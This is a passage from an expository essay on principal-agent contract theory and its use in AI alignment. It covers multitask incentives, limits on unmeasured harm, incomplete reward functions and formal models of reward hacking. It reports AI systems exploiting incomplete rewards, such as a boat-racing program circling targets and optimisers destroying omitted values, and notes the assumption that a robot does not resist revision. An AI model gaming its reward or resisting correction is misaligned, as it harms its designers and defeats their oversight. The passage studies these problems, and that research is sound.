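If the agent can both steal output and exaggerate it, his share has to be high enough to stop the theft and low enough to stop the exaggeration. No fixed share does both when he keeps 60% of what he steals and exaggeration costs him only 0.4 per unit, because stopping the theft takes a share of at least 60% and stopping the exaggeration takes a share of at most 40%.

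Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, make a similar point about a principal who knows the agent's costs. If manipulating the measure wastes resources, she should weigh that waste against the extra real work that stronger incentives produce. They add that, for a suitable cost of manipulation, the best incentives are the same as in their main model, where the problem is random error in the measure.

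### Tasks that nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study how paying an agent for one task draws his effort away from his other tasks. They discuss a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop fostering curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the skills that the tests cover.

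In their model, activity 1 (test skills) is measurable and activity 2 (higher-order thinking) is not. A unit of each is worth B₁ and B₂ to the principal. If the measure of activity 1 is exact, the best rate of pay for it is

B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂/C₂₂),

where C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of activity 2 that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of activity 1. The rate is therefore the value of better test results minus the value of what they displace. Suppose a unit of test skills is worth 1 and a unit of higher-order thinking is worth 2. If each unit of the first displaces 0.4 of the second, the rate should be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If it displaces 0.6, the rate should be −0.2, and the school would do best to penalise high scores. A teacher could always lower the scores at no cost to himself, so in practice the best rate would be zero, even though the tests are accurate and the skills are worth having.

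If one teaching activity makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay more for test results than they are worth in themselves.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure whether her builder finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worthless to her if he neglects these entirely. The builder does not mind working up to a certain number of hours. They prove that a fixed fee is then the best linear contract, even if he is risk neutral. Under a fixed fee he is willing to divide those hours as she asks, but if she rewards speed even slightly, he spends all his time on speed.

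The result depends on the builder doing some useful work without being paid for results. Carroll's model gives a similar answer when it includes such an agent. Suppose the principal in the running example also knows of a harmless free action that yields 0.8 on average. Paying nothing guarantees her 0.8, while the half share guarantees 1. If unknown actions may do unmeasured harm of up to H = 0.5, the half share guarantees only 0.5 and a very small share about 0.3, while paying nothing still guarantees 0.8. She should therefore stop rewarding output once H exceeds 0.2.

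Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same idea to explain why fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of sales while managers of company-owned stores typically get no explicit incentives. A franchisee has a reason to protect the store's long-run value because he owns it, but strong rewards for this month's sales would lead a salaried manager to run the store down. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein's research on electronics firms, which found that difficulty in measuring individual sales best predicted the use of an in-house sales force. Both facts fit the theory, though the second also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's separate explanation that firms can more easily stop employees from selling other companies' products.

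### Limiting, measuring or forbidding harm

A principal who cannot fix the contract may still be able to limit the harm an agent can do. Her guarantee rises by as much as she lowers the largest possible harm. For example, cutting that harm from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the half share's guarantee from 0.5 to 0.8. She can do this without knowing what the harmful actions are, since a spending limit or a locked door can reduce the damage from any of them.

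She could also start measuring the harm. Carroll's theorem for several observed quantities pays a fixed rate for each, and here the rate for harm would be negative. Limited liability makes this expensive, because she cannot fine an agent who has produced nothing. To leave room for deductions, she has to pay him a share of

output − harm + H,

which means that he receives something even for doing nothing. With H = 1, the best share is about 45%, and he collects 0.45 for being idle and harmless. The guarantee from the best such contract is 5 − 2√(4 + H).

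| Largest possible harm H | Nobody measures it | The principal measures it exactly | She can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |

Once H reaches 2.25, there is no guarantee even with perfect measurement. Unreliable measurement weakens the guarantee further. If inspectors catch a harm of 1 only half the time, the deduction must be twice as large to have the same effect, and the allowance that covers it must also double. The guarantee then falls from 0.53 to 0.10.

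This remedy requires some measure of every important effect. In Zuo's result for an agent with several tasks, for example, the recommended contract sets a rate for each measured task, so it cannot include a rate for an unmeasured one.

Forbidding an action is often easier than measuring how much of it the agent does. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of personal telephone calls at work, where an employer can enforce a complete ban more easily than a limit of 2% of working hours. In their model, the principal should forbid more activities when pay depends less on performance. A salesperson on commission loses income by making personal calls and will keep them short, but an office worker on a fixed wage doesn't have that reason to limit them. The principal may even do best to forbid an activity that is more valuable than one she allows, if the agent would spend far too much time on it.

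The principal cannot ban an action that has never occurred to her, because a ban must describe the action. A list of forbidden actions therefore lowers H only for the harms she can imagine, whereas a general limit on what the agent can reach also covers some she cannot. The limit may also exclude an unforeseen action that would have been good for her.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that the principal give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. Then neither worker can neglect an unmeasured task in favour of a well-paid one. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and speed and care on the same job usually can't be.

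### When a designer leaves out part of what she values

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a contract with an artificial agent's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour during training. Both are usually incomplete because the people who write them cannot think of every circumstance, find that covering them all takes too much effort, or care about things they do not know how to specify. For example, one boat-racing program scored points by circling the targets and never finished the race.

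One lesson drawn from Holmstrom and Milgrom is that a designer may do better to reward an easily measured goal only weakly. For example, if a self-driving car is rewarded precisely for speed but only crudely for cooperating with other drivers, a strong reward for speed may ruin the cooperation.

In their main example, a robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward does not mention vases. A person with the same contract would walk around the vase, because the law, the employer's likely reaction and the person's own sense of shame all add terms that the contract leaves out.

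The running example shows roughly how much these implied terms are worth. Suppose the agent himself suffers half of any harm he causes, through guilt or a damaged reputation. Under the half-share contract, a harmful free action must yield at least 2 + H to tempt him, and the principal's guarantee is 1 − H/2 instead of 1 − H. If he suffered all of the harm, the guarantee would be 1 again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that artificial agents will need some way to consult such outside norms. They don't think designers can just build the norms in, because whether it is all right to break a vase depends on circumstances such as whether the boxes contain urgent medical supplies or whether the vase is sacred.

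Their argument is an analogy, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes it as mostly a conceptual framework. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a formal model in which a person values L attributes of the world and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes. If its optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because the robot can always lower it further to improve an attribute in the objective.

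In one of their examples, the attributes are a website's advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of its community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, revenue and quality start at 3, and diversity and well-being start at 6.4. If the objective covers only revenue and quality, total value first rises from 18.8 to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, so the incomplete objective can look successful for some time. Total value then falls to 14.1, with diversity and well-being at zero.

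The loss is limited here because well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and if pushing the world very far in any direction always becomes either impossible or undesirable. This is worse than the loss of H in the running example, where Nature had to attach the harm to an action. This robot does harm in every case because it takes resources from the omitted attributes to increase the rewarded ones.

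Under the max-min rule, the designer should switch the robot off immediately, because in the worst case the robot slightly increases a rewarded attribute and destroys a huge amount of another. Likewise, a principal who sets no limit on H pays the agent nothing.

For a more useful answer, they assume that the robot never wastes resources and takes from an omitted attribute only as much as a rewarded one needs. The designer can then reward the attributes that currently matter most and revise the list often. Each short stretch of optimisation is an improvement, provided the robot changes the world slowly compared with the revisions and does not resist them. If the robot can also hold the omitted attributes constant, repeated revision leads to the best possible state. In contracting terms, both remedies limit H without relying on a cleverer reward for the same measures.

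In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that earlier work left it unclear whether catastrophic cases are easy to avoid. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes, and give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about her preferences. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, because doing great damage takes competence. They recommend limiting the agent's capabilities, and prove that the right limit makes the agent both safe and valuable. The proof assumes their conditions, and how closely real systems meet them is an open question.

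Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to language models and similar systems. An evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter, and the agent puts too little effort into the others. They argue that giving an agent more tools makes this problem worse, because the number of possible interactions between tools grows with the square of the number of tools. Suppose half the pairs of tools interact and the evaluators can cover three qualities per tool. With 10 tools they cover at most 92% of the qualities, and with 100 tools at most 12%.

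Wang and Huang's theorem shows that some distortion is unavoidable, but not that it is large. In their model, the agent puts weight λ on the evaluation and the rest on what the designer really wants. If there are two equally valuable qualities, one of them unmeasured, and the value of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, the designer loses about 0.1% of the possible value when λ is 0.1 and 23% when λ is 0.9. The result therefore matters most for agents that care about little besides their score.

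### An agent that payment does not move

Carroll's guarantee also assumes that the agent always chooses the action that gives him the highest payoff. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) drops this assumption. The agent may choose any action whose payoff is within δ of the best available to him, and the principal plans for the one that is worst for her.

In the running example, an agent who may give up as much as δ may choose an action that pays him up to δ less than honest work, just as an agent with a private benefit of δ would. The guarantee is therefore the same, (2 − √(1 + δ))². It falls to 0.60 when δ is 0.5 and to zero when δ is 3. The formula also covers an agent who cares about money but cares more about something else, with δ equal to the most money he would give up for it.

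If the agent ignores pay, the principal cannot use U₀(w) to predict what he will do. He may still serve her well. For example, a craftsman who takes pride in honest work would produce 4 on average without pay, and any share she offered him would be wasted. But she could know this only by knowing him, and no contract would make it more certain.

For an artificial agent, the reward function takes the place of pay, but the designer chooses it, so the agent need not start with interests of its own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a conflict still arises when the stated reward differs from what the designer values, because the agent then pursues the reward at her expense. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* treats the reward model as a contract and the language model as the agent. Its model includes an entropy term, so the language model does not always choose whatever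 scores highest.

The other difference is that a reward in training is only a number, so the designer gives up nothing by handing it out. She does not need the half share, which was a compromise between paying the agent and keeping the output, or have to worry about limited liability. She can set the agent's reward equal to everything it produces, less its costs, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare to selling the firm to the agent. In the running example, such an agent would never choose an action with a surplus below 3, so the designer would be guaranteed 3 instead of 1. With unmeasured harm, she would be guaranteed 3 − H, where H is as large as before.
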